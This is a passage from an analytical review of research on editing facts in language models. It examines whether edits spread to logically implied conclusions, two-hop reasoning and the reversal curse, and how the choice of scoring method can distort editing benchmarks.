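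The examples of failure show that the overlap between gradients has little to do with logic. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar, so an edit can easily spread to a statement it contradicts. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, a model might also answer "Syria", and the gradient for that answer was closer to the edit's gradient than the one for "Arabic" was.

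### Training an editor to change conclusions

If the difficulty was finding the right change for a conclusion, perhaps an editor could learn to find it. Li and colleagues retrained MEND with this aim. MEND's usual training minimises

L = −log P*(a | q′) + KL(P(· | u) ‖ P*(· | u)).

P gives the model's probabilities before the edit and P* those after it. The first term covers a reworded question q′ with its new answer a, and the second covers an unrelated question u. The retrained version added a third term,

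−log P*(aᵢ | qᵢ),

where qᵢ is a question about a conclusion and aᵢ is the answer that follows by the rule. MEND thus had a direct incentive to carry edits through to conclusions, just as it had always had one to carry them through to rewordings. The test used the same rules as the training, with different people and places.

Retraining MEND with the extra term failed on the smaller test, which had six facts and three conclusions. It raised the establish rate for conclusions from 12.61% to 14.01% but lowered the update rate from 10.77% to 9.64%. Ordinary MEND's 10.77% was no better than the 10.99% it had reached on BART with the full knowledge sets, so crowding among the edits was evidently not what kept its update rate low.

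One possible reason is that an edit about Franklin and London doesn't contain the word "UK". MEND's auxiliary networks work on the gradient from the new fact, and they would have to get London's country from what the model already knows. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) did better by training similar networks on dependent questions. It reached 22.4% on questions whose answers the edit did not state, against 8.2% for MEND.

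### Giving the model its premises

The researchers also checked whether the inference was too hard for such a small model. They put both premises in front of each question, mixed with randomly chosen unrelated facts, and trained BART to answer. It got 84.59% of the conclusions right in the establish phase and 84.35% after the update.

A model with 110 million weights could produce "UK" when its input included the premises that Franklin was in London and London was in the UK, but it mostly failed when those premises were in its weights instead. Li and colleagues took this as confirmation that the hard part was finding the right change to the weights, and that the inference was easy once a model had been trained on it.

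However, the task was easier than it looks, because the correct answer always appears in the premises. Every rule in the dataset comes from a triangle of three entities, and any two sides mention all three. A model could do well by learning to pick out the name of a country from the prompt, without learning anything like the rule, although the unrelated facts make this a little harder. The 84% shows that BART could find the conclusion in a short text, but is weaker evidence that BART could reason from one fact to another.

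### Keeping the rule outside the model

A program can also store the rule and use the model only to look up facts. Li and colleagues did this with backward and forward chaining, two methods from older reasoning systems, to see how far the editing methods fell short of applying the rules perfectly.

**Backward chaining** starts when someone asks a question. To find Franklin's country, the program looks up the rule and queries the model for the city Franklin is from. If the model outputs "London", the program queries for the country London is in and returns the answer.

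**Forward chaining** starts when a new fact arrives. After Franklin's city changes to London, the program queries the model for London's country, applies the rule, and edits the model a second time to add that Franklin is from the UK. The program sends later questions about his country directly to the model.

| Method on GPT-2 XL | Conclusions established | Changed conclusions updated | Unaffected conclusions kept |
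|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 19.99 | 9.70 | 38.44 |
| Fine-tuning, forward chaining | not reported | 86.28 | 39.15 |
| Fine-tuning, backward chaining | 98.21 | 76.79 | 38.85 |
| MEMIT alone | 0.54 | 0.68 | 94.15 |
| MEMIT, forward chaining | not reported | 22.06 | 81.11 |
| MEMIT, backward chaining | 14.19 | 30.59 | 62.97 |

After fine-tuning, a backward-chaining program that asked the model for the premises and combined the answers got 98.21% of the conclusions right. When the researchers asked the same model for the conclusions directly, it got 19.99% right. Like the model in the worked example, it could supply the premises for nearly every conclusion but usually failed to combine them.

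After the edits, backward chaining still recovered 76.79% of the changed conclusions. The loss probably came from unedited premises, about a quarter of which had been damaged by fine-tuning. Forward chaining did better, at 86.28%, perhaps because fine-tuning is very good at making a model repeat what it has just learned. But forward chaining stores each conclusion in the model, so if Franklin moves again, the program will have to work out his country again and make another edit.

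MEMIT gained much less from either approach. It had established only about a third of the specific facts, and backward chaining can't get the right country from the wrong city. Its score still rose from 0.68% to 30.59%, which shows that the edited model often got a conclusion wrong even though it held both premises.

The preprint gives another odd figure here, a gain of 85.6 points from forward chaining with fine-tuning. Subtracting fine-tuning's own baseline of 9.70 from 86.28 gives 76.58. The printed gain equals 86.28 minus 0.68, so the calculation seems to have used MEMIT's baseline by mistake. The other gains in the update rate use the right baselines. With the correction, forward chaining still beats backward chaining by more than nine points for fine-tuning.

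Both approaches can also change conclusions that should stay the same. Backward chaining needs consistent answers to two questions instead of one, so instability in the facts has more chances to affect the conclusion. Forward chaining makes more edits, and each extra edit can disturb something else. Only MEMIT became less consistent on unaffected conclusions, with its rate dropping by 13 points with forward chaining and 31 with backward chaining. Fine-tuning's rate rose by less than a point, but it was already poor. MEMIT's drop is less serious than it seems because nearly all the answers it had previously left unchanged were wrong.

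### What the researchers concluded

Li and colleagues concluded that the specialised editing methods generally succeeded less often than plain fine-tuning, depended heavily on the exact wording of a fact, and were poor at deriving its consequences. They recommended that future methods borrow from how databases handle dependencies, and the success of chaining gave this recommendation some support.

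They also pointed out that the test the methods failed was a simple one. Each knowledge set had a single rule and no contradictions between facts and conclusions. Real collections of facts have many rules, some of which hold only with a certain probability, and contain entries that contradict each other.

The experiments give strong evidence that these edited models could hold two premises without using them to answer a question about the conclusion. The gap between 19.99% and 98.21% doesn't depend on either of the doubtful table entries. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that language models don't internalise rules stated in words. That evidence consists of a tiny difference between two BART models and a pair of GPT-2 XL rows that may be the same row printed twice.

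## Had the model learned the rule before the facts were edited?

Fine-tuned GPT-2 XL had probably not learned the rule to any useful extent, since it got just 19.99% of the conclusions right before Li and colleagues edited anything. An edit can only spread through a rule that the model was already using, so for most conclusions the update phase tested a rule that had shown no sign of working.

The share that the model derived is probably smaller still, because some right answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model derives a share r of the conclusions by the rule and guesses the rest with a success rate of g. Its establish rate is then

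E = r + (1 − r)g.

For GPT-2 XL, E was 19.99% and random guessing scored 8.41%, so r is about 12.6%, or one and a half of the 12 conclusions in a knowledge set. For fine-tuned BART, E was 17.80%. Unedited BART got 11.59% right, and using that figure as g gives an r of about 7%. These estimates are, if anything, too high, because they count every stored conclusion as a derived one.

If GPT-2 XL had gone on deriving that eighth of the conclusions after the edits and guessing the rest, its update rate would have been about 20%. It was 9.70%, hardly better than guessing. Damage to the premises can't explain much of the drop, because backward chaining still got 76.79% of the changed conclusions right, and a loss of that size would have lowered the update rate only to about 18%. So the model had probably stored most of that eighth too. The guessing rate is a rough figure, though, and fine-tuned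 BART scored below it after the edits. For the other seven eighths, the update rate shows only that conclusions that were wrong before the edit were mostly wrong after it.

A simple fix is to score only the conclusions that the model got right before the edit. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) does this for questions that link two facts, such as who is head of state of the country a person is a citizen of. Qwen2.5-7B answered 54% of 213 such questions correctly from its own knowledge. After fine-tuning changed one of the linked facts, it gave the new correct answer to only 37% of the questions it had previously got right. This is much better evidence that an edit failed to spread, although the model may have memorized some of its original correct answers rather than worked them out from the two facts.

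### Why an answer is wrong, and why it is right

Suppose an edited model puts Franklin in London but gets his country wrong. It may never have learned the rule that connects cities to countries. It may have learned the rule but be unable to combine two facts from its weights without writing out the steps. It may not have learned which country London is in. Or it may have stored "Franklin is from the USA" as a separate fact, which overrides any answer it could derive.

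These explanations predict different answers to further questions.

| Explanation | Asked for each premise | Asked to write out the steps | Given both premises in the prompt | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Any country |
| Cannot combine the facts directly | Right | Right | Right | "London", or any country |
| Missing premise | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Any country |
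| Old stored conclusion | Right | Usually right | Usually right | "USA" |

The exact-match score discards the differences between answers in the last column, since "USA", "London" and "France" all count as 0. Results in the middle columns count in the model's favour only if it chose the steps itself. If the researcher tells it to name the city first and then the city's country, the researcher has supplied the rule.

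Before any edit, the old stored conclusion is the right answer, so it can't explain the low establish rate. Missing premises can't explain it either for fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, because backward chaining got 98.21% of the conclusions right using the same model. The explanations in the first two rows remain, and the 2023 experiments can't distinguish between them, because backward chaining applied the rule outside the model and BART needed special training before it got 84.59% with the premises in its prompt.

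A right answer is just as ambiguous. The model may have derived it, stored it or guessed a common answer. If eight of the twelve people in a knowledge set are American, a model that always answers "USA" is right 67% of the time.

### Facts that a model cannot turn round

Research on simpler rules shows that a model can easily have a rule and fail to use it. The simplest of these rules, that if A is B then B is A, has one premise. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as the director of an imaginary film, with 30 rewordings of each fact. Then they gave the model a description and asked for the name. The largest model got 96.7% right when the training sentences had put the description first, but none right when they had put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random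 one.

The training text also described other celebrities in both orders, so the models had examples of the rule to learn from. They could reverse a fact given in the prompt but not one they had learned in training.

The same pattern appeared with real people, although GPT-4's exact training data is not public. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

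In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced reversal failures to the order of the names. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. If the training text includes "A is the father of B", a model needs to know how fathers and sons relate to answer "Who is the son of A?", but it is still given A and has to name B. With suitable training, models got over 95% of such questions right, although no sentence had called B the son of A. Accuracy fell sharply when models were given B and had to name A. It fell just as much for relations like friendship, where the same word works in both directions.

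This matters for Li and colleagues' dataset because many of its candidate rules require a reversal. Franklin's country is an easy case, since the facts run from Franklin to London and from London to the UK. A harder case is the rule that if a character is from a novel and a person created the character, then that person wrote the novel. The question starts from the novel but the facts start from the character, so the model has to work backwards from the novel to the character to find the author. Two of the three candidate rules from each triangle can require a reversal like this. A model could know such a rule and still fail, and averaging over all the rules hides the difference between those that require a reversal and those that don't.

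*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also gives a mathematical account of the failure. It proves, for a simplified model, that the forward and reverse directions occupy separate blocks of a weight matrix, and that training only on forward statements leaves the reverse block at zero.

Success at reversal does not show that a model applies a rule, either. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that produce correct reversals. These methods worked only when training made the model predict the name it would later have to supply. Evidence from the model's internals suggested that it stored the two directions as separate entries, which are stored conclusions in the terms of the Franklin test.

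### Rules that work only when the model writes out a step

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated knowing a rule from using it in one step. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people until the models could recall birth dates and university subjects almost perfectly. They then taught the models to answer questions that required a small operation on one of those facts, and tested them on people who had not appeared in those questions. Some models learned to answer directly, while others learned to write the fact down first.

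| Task | People in the training questions | Baseline (%) | Direct answer (%) | Fact written first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Does one person's subject rank above another's? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |

The most telling case is the ranking of 100 subjects, which Allen-Zhu and Li made up by giving each subject an arbitrary "luckiness" score, so no model could have learned it from other text. A model that wrote the two subjects down first compared them correctly 99.6% of the time, so it had clearly learned the ranking. A test of direct answers alone would have shown 53.9% accuracy and suggested that the model had learned almost nothing. Practice with written steps didn't carry over to direct answers, where the same model scored only 55.0%.

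### Combining two trained facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran something very close to an establish phase on more capable models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They invented 693 trios of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 trios, the training data included both the two separate facts and the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and they tested whether the models could answer the combined question.

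The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined question when they could write out the steps, but they performed at chance when they could not. Hundreds of worked examples of the rule had not taught them to apply it directly to new pairs of facts. Balesni and colleagues also tried forcing Llama 3 to store the two facts in the right order across its layers and rewarding it for representing the spouse internally, but neither worked.

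Llama 3 did answer some combined questions directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also had some success when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes answer who created that person's favourite language. Accuracy here was about 20%. Since the model could recall only about 65% of the real facts, it combined perhaps a third of the pairs that it could have.

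Moving Franklin to London resembles the mixed condition, because models learn London's country in their original training. But Li and colleagues changed 20 of the 24 specific facts at random. If each conclusion has its own two premises, both premises would have been replaced for roughly two thirds of the conclusions. Even GPT-4o was at chance when both premises were replaced, so we should expect a very low update rate whether or not the model knows the rule.

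### Why the second step fails

Balesni and colleagues suspected a mismatch between producing a name as an answer and using it to look up another fact. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay". To find Hay's birthplace without writing out intermediate steps, the model needs an internal representation of Hay that can start a second lookup, and training on the first fact does not encourage that representation to form.

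*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this from small models trained from scratch on symbols. These models combined two facts reliably only if the second fact had served as the second step in some combined question during training. If they had learned it only as a separate fact, their accuracy stayed near chance. In the Franklin example, the model would need to have learned London's country and also to have been trained to use that fact to answer a question about somebody else's country.

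Shi's experiments show the same problem in edited models. After fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion weights recalled their new facts 97–100% of the time, but correctly answered only 30% of the questions that required combining a new fact with an old one. They had scored 51–54% on such questions with the original facts.

Shi then replaced one internal state, at the words that describe the intermediate answer ("the country she is a citizen of"), with the state that the original model has when it processes the new country's name. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's score from 21–28% to about 54%, with smaller gains for the other two models. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The edited models could still take the second step once they had the new country in a usable form, so their wrong answers did not come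 from a missing rule.

Their mistakes also fit this explanation. In 25 to 56% of the errors, the model gave the intermediate answer, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. This is like answering "London" when asked for Franklin's country.

### What more recent models can do

Some language models can combine facts without writing out the steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately. Few texts are likely to state the answer to such a question, and always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

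| Model | Two linked facts (%) | Three linked facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. There is also a small chance that Gemini reasoned without showing it, because its reasoning can't be switched off and Greenblatt could only reject answers that came back with visible reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. All of these models now have successors, but their scores are enough to show that a model can derive answers from facts in its weights.

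*Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions, found that even when models got every component question right, they answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly if they had to reply directly. Written reasoning reduced the error rate at every step.

Model size and the amount of training seem to matter a great deal. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tested newly trained models on birth years. Every model scored at least 99.1% on one-step questions. On two-step questions, most were close to guessing, and only the transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), reached about 50%. BART and GPT-2 XL were both much smaller, so their failure in 2023 is weak evidence about language models in general.

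### Learning a fact by training and by reading

If the obstacle lies in how training stores facts, the model should make better use of the same facts when they are in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave the model the same information either by fine-tuning it on a set of documents or by putting the documents in its prompt. For the largest dataset, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because many repeated each other and long prompts made the model perform worse.

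The model scored nearly perfectly on the invented celebrities from the reversal experiments when the facts were in its prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning. The researchers also wrote syllogisms with nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and tested whether the model would conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave better results than chance here, possibly because word associations alone can lead to the right answer in some syllogisms, but putting the statements in the prompt worked much better.

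The gap was smaller in a more realistic dataset, which described 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. But when the only fact the documents gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, even having everything in the prompt helped very little. Some of the success elsewhere may therefore have come from extra clues in the documents.

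Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a model write out what followed from the documents and adding those inferences to the training data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than the one with the documents in its prompt. This fix is practical, but it would mislead anyone running an establish-then-update test. The establish rate for conclusions would rise because the model had stored more conclusions, and those stored conclusions would go out of date at the next edit, as they do with forward chaining.

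### Controls that would identify a learned rule

Six controls can help to show whether a model has learned a rule before anyone edits its facts.

| Control | If the model does well | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Leave some conclusions out of training | It did not simply memorise them from the knowledge set | It may have no rule, or be unable to combine the facts directly |
| Use invented people and places | It did not recall the conclusions from its original training | Earlier success with real names was probably storage |
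| Train on the same facts without the rule | Being taught the rule was unnecessary | If it does well with the rule, the teaching worked |
| Teach an arbitrary or reversed rule | It learned the rule from the test itself | It may have relied on familiar associations before |
| Compare with always giving the most common answer | A score well above this baseline is not just guessing | A score near the baseline may be nothing more than guessing |
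| Put the premises in the prompt | It can reach the conclusion from text | It may have no rule, or be distracted by other text |

Li and colleagues had versions of three of these: fine-tuning with and without rule training, a random baseline, and premises in the prompt. The rule training made no real difference, which could mean either that it taught the models nothing or that they learned the rule but couldn't apply it to facts in their weights. A baseline that always gives the most common answer could score higher than the random one, which would leave even less of the establish rate to explain.

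Testing an arbitrary rule would add the most evidence that the model had learned the rule before the edit. Li and colleagues kept only plausible rules, and a model may know from its original training that people from London are usually from the UK. If the rule were instead that everyone from a British city carries a red card and everyone from an American city a blue one, no earlier text would give Franklin's colour. A model that answered such held-out questions correctly at well above the rate for guessing must have used the rule. A reversed rule is even harder to satisfy by accident. If the rule assigns people from British cities to the USA and people from American cities to the UK, a model that follows it has to answer "USA" for Turing, even though its original training text links him to the UK.

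A model may do badly on the test even if it has learned the rule. Invented names can lower performance, and Lampinen and colleagues saw signs that models did worse with the facts in the prompt when nonsense replaced plausible names. Putting the premises in the prompt can also fail as a control. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to guess at random when the prompt contained distracting premises as well as the relevant ones. Without distractors, the test is too easy because the model can pick the only country in the prompt. It is better to run both versions, plus a third in which the model can write out its steps.

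A failure also shows less if the model had little practice with the rule. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on the rule that if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. They tested it on new people, with both premises in the prompt. Accuracy was near zero after 50,000 training examples and 47.6% after 100,000. Even 47.6% may overstate what the model learned, because if the prompt named only three people, choosing between B and C at random would score 50%. A knowledge set with 12 conclusions gives a small model very little chance to learn an unfamiliar rule.

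## How should unchanged and changed answers be scored?

An unedited model has a consistency rate of 100%, and a model can also score high by repeating wrong answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT kept 94.15% of the unaffected conclusions after establishing only 0.54% of all conclusions.

Other tests have the same weakness. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits in a row to each of three models. One method they used, GRACE, keeps edits in an added module and leaves the original weights alone. Models edited with GRACE scored 100% on unrelated questions but, under realistic conditions, answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly.

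Averaging both kinds of question into one score can make an unedited model look as good as an edited one. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared four editing methods on RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' dataset for testing the consequences of edits. When GPT-J wrote its answers freely, the best method scored 53.7% and the unedited model 54.3%. RippleEdits includes questions that the model could already answer and should still answer the same way, and an unedited model gets all of those right by design.

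A test can also have the opposite fault of including no questions whose answers should stay the same. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, built an editor that could recite a stored edit, reason over retrieved text, or ignore the edits and answer from the model's own knowledge. Singh tried every action on 1,689 questions from three datasets. Ignoring the edits was never the only action that worked, so being able to ignore them could not improve an editor's best possible score on these datasets. Choosing the best action for each question beat a fixed policy only after Singh hid the relevant edit for half the questions, and the difference was then 4.2 percentage points.

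Researchers can also test an unedited model by accident. Singh found that one setting in EasyEdit, a widely used editing toolkit, restores the original weights before the program returns, so any questions asked after that test the unedited model. The consistency rate would then be 100%, which would not reveal the mistake.

### Raw, conditional and joint scores

The consistency and update rates are raw scores, which count every question whether or not the model answered it correctly before the edit. A conditional score counts only the questions that the model got right before the edit. A joint score is the share of all questions that the model got right both before and after the edit. When an edit changes a conclusion, the right answer after the edit is the new one.

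These scores can rank two methods in opposite orders. In this invented example, each method is tested on 100 conclusions that should stay the same and 100 that should change. Method A establishes 20% of the conclusions and method B establishes 80%.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| **100 unaffected conclusions** | | |
| Right before the edit | 20 | 80 |
| Right before and still right | 18 | 68 |
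| Wrong before, same wrong answer after | 76 | 4 |
| Raw score (consistency rate) | 94% | 72% |
| Conditional score | 90% | 85% |
| Joint score | 18% | 68% |
| **100 changed conclusions** | | |
| Right before the edit | 20 | 80 |
| Right before and right after | 12 | 40 |
| Wrong before, right after | 4 | 2 |
| Raw score (update rate) | 16% | 42% |
| Conditional score | 60% | 50% |
| Joint score | 12% | 40% |

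On raw scores, A looks better at preserving answers and B looks better at changing them, but 76 repeated mistakes account for most of A's 94%. The conditional scores exclude those mistakes and put A ahead on both halves of the test, while the joint scores put B far ahead on both.

The conditional and joint scores answer different questions. If E is the establish rate and K the conditional score, the joint score is

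J = E × K.

K measures how well the edit treated what the model already knew, which matters for testing whether edits spread through a rule. J measures how much correct knowledge the user ends up with. Method A's high K and low E mean that it handled a small amount of knowledge well.

A's conditional scores are also less certain, because each depends on only 20 questions. If the answers are independent, the standard error of A's 60% is about 11 points, compared with 6 points for B's 50%, so A's ten-point lead could easily be due to chance.

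Even with conditional scoring, an unedited model still gets 100% on the unaffected conclusions. The changed conclusions therefore need to be scored as well, since an unedited model gets zero on them.

### Scoring only what the model knows

Researchers usually deal with missing knowledge by removing the questions that depend on it. In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues scored a question only if the edit had succeeded and the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. For example, if an edit changed who someone's mother was, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children before asking it who the person's siblings were.

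This makes failures much easier to interpret, but it removes many of the test questions. For GPT-3, 94% of the questions about popular subjects remained, but only 55% of those about recent facts. For GPT-2, only 29% of the questions about recent facts remained. The stronger model was therefore tested on many questions that the weaker one was not, and these were probably the more obscure ones.

Some of the remaining groups look very small. RippleEdits has about one question for every two edits on whether a model keeps existing correct answers, such as a person's known siblings, when an edit adds another. On these questions, GPT-2 edited with MEMIT scored 100% for recent facts, 20% for random facts and 100% for popular subjects. Such large differences suggest that only a few questions were left.

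If methods start from the same model, filtering on what it knew before the edit leaves them all with the same questions. Filtering on whether the edit succeeded can leave them with different questions, because a method that fails on every difficult edit is scored only on the easy ones. In an establish-then-update test, even the first filter can produce different questions, because each method may have taught the model different facts in the establish phase.

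*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a recent example of this problem. It tests models that generate text by filling in blanks, using 100 edits from RippleEdits, and averages each score over the edits that succeeded. Different edits succeeded in different conditions, so the averages cover different questions. On the edits that succeeded in both conditions, one model scored 0.33 for logical consequences in each condition, and the other scored 0.50 in each. But there were only nine such edits for the first model and eight for the second, far too few to show that the conditions were equally good.

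Zhong and colleagues filtered MQuAKE once, when they built it, dropping every chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall. Every method is therefore tested on the same questions, but those questions were selected to fit GPT-J. GPT-J recalled every fact in 100% of the chains, whereas Vicuna-7B, which was not used in the filtering, did so for only 62.4%.

Before any edits, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the chained questions correctly and Vicuna 30.2%. Dividing each score by the share of chains whose facts the model knew reverses the order, giving 40.5% for GPT-J and 48.4% for Vicuna. The 48.4% figure is rough, since Vicuna may have answered some questions without knowing every fact in the chain. MQuAKE's scoring is also generous because it words each question three ways and counts the chain as correct if the model gets any one of them right. A model with an independent 15% chance on each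 wording would score 39%.

Zhong and colleagues make their results easier to interpret by reporting the share of chains for which the edited model could recall every separate fact. After ROME edited GPT-J, this share was 84.6%, while accuracy on the chained questions was 7.4%. Even without removing any questions, it is clear that missing facts explain only a small part of the failure.

Liu and colleagues, who developed PropMEND, did not filter RippleEdits because they wanted to test every method on the same questions. Their small Llama model, with 1 billion weights, therefore had to answer many questions about facts it had never learned. A model that hasn't learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, even after an edit teaches it that Starmer holds the office. Liu and colleagues considered this a serious limitation of the dataset and built another one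 around well-known people and places.

Neither choice is good enough alone, but researchers can easily report both. For the changed conclusions and the unaffected ones separately, a results table should give:

- the joint score on every question, counting failed edits as failures
- the establish rate and the conditional score, with the number of questions behind it
- the conditional score on the questions that every method had right before the edit, again with the number
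- the same figures for the unedited model

Scoring both methods only on the questions they share can change the result. Suppose methods A and B both knew 16 of the changed conclusions in the example, and A updated 9 of them while B updated 12. A's conditional score is then 56% and B's is 75%, although A led by ten points when each method was scored on its own questions. B scored lower there because its questions included harder conclusions that A had never established. Sixteen questions are too few to settle which method updates better, so the table should include the number of shared questions.

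An early comparison on RippleEdits suggested that Singh's editor lost to methods that change a model's weights. Singh had to revise that conclusion after a stricter comparison, which used the same subjects for every method and checked that each edit had taken hold. In that comparison, the editor beat ROME on both models tested but lost to simply retrieving the new fact and putting it in the prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, the unedited model scored 15.2% and ROME scored 14.5%, so ROME's score was no evidence that its edits had spread.

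### Answers that appear in the edit

A model can answer some questions about consequences by repeating a word from the edit. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, RippleEdits may include a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Prince founded the label, so the answer is the name in the edit. A model that has just learned to produce that name has a good chance of being right without connecting the two facts.

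Liu and colleagues found that the edit stated the answer to 31.9% of the propagation questions in their RippleEdits test set, though the question counts in their results give 29.4%. The share is highest, at 46.4% by those counts, among the questions that test whether an edit spread. They split these questions into two groups and scored each group separately.

| Method | Answer stated in the edit (%) | Answer not stated (%) |
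|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Continued pretraining | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |

Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the text of the new fact word by word. It raised accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0% where the model could copy the answer, and lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% where it could not. Combining the two groups would show a rise from about 10% to 39%, which would make the method look fairly good at spreading edits. The 1.4-point drop where the model could not copy may be noise, but it shows no sign of improvement.

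MEMIT scores poorly on the first group, but on the second it scores best among the methods in this table that change weights. Anyone choosing a method by its combined score would pick continued pretraining over MEMIT.

Moving Franklin to London avoids this problem if it is the only edit, but Li and colleagues edited 20 of the 24 specific facts at once. Since each answer appears in one of the premises, the new facts must have contained many of the answers. This seems to have helped the models little, since fine-tuned GPT-2 XL still got only 9.70% of the changed conclusions right. A more successful method would need separate scores for answers that appeared in the edits and answers that didn't.

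### Feeding in the right answer

Many editing studies use teacher forcing, in which the researcher feeds in the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model predicts each next token. The model never writes a complete answer. Suppose the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name is one token. A model that would have answered "Albert Einstein" gets the first token wrong, but the researcher then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to guess. If the model predicts both, it scores 67%, even though its own answer would have been wrong.

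Yang and colleagues measured how much this and other conveniences inflate the results. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited each model on questions it had got wrong. Methods with reported success rates of about 96% averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7B-chat when the model wrote its own answers and another language model judged them. The drop came mainly from the change in scoring rather than the new questions, since the same change lowered the average across three models from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, the older dataset that Li and colleagues extended.

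They also changed each part of the scoring separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. The table orders their results to show how the score changed at each step. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change in scoring | Fine-tuning (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | WISE (%) | GRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, right answer fed in | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
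| Instructions added to the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model writes its own answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

WISE, like GRACE, keeps its edits in an added memory. Both methods look excellent in the first row and almost useless in the last. GRACE fails when the question comes with instructions, presumably because the input no longer matches the stored edit.

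For fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT, cutting answers off at the length of the target is a bigger problem than feeding in the right answer. ROME loses 8 points when the model has to write its own answer and 23 when it decides when to stop. The earlier rows score only the shortened answers, which hides whatever came next. One model gave the correct date for a question about April Fools' Day and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another repeated the right name over and over.

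These endings are faults in a product, but they don't all mean the model lacks the fact. A model that answers "UK UK UK" when asked for Franklin's country has updated the conclusion but has trouble stopping. The 38.5% figure combines these problems, so it understates how often the edited models had the new fact.

Cohen and colleagues instead let the model write up to 20 tokens and counted the answer as correct if the target appeared anywhere in the text. This allows for extra words, but it can also accept a wrong answer that happens to contain the target. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, the model had to say where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. It wrote that he was in the Italian Parliament, then added much later that he was born in Rome. The answer counted as correct because the target was "Rome". In their hand-checked sample, such errors became more common in answers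 longer than about 30 tokens.

The scoring method can determine which editing method ranks first. On CounterFact, a standard dataset of false facts, Pohl and colleagues first checked whether GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. By this measure, MEMIT scored 86.6% and putting the new facts in the prompt scored 79.4%. When GPT-J had to write the answer, the prompt scored 51.1% and MEMIT 46.2%. Using a language model to judge the answers does not always make scoring more accurate. On RippleEdits, one judge agreed with human raters 90.3% of the time, barely more than simple text matching at 89.6%, and a smaller judge agreed only 75.7% of the time.

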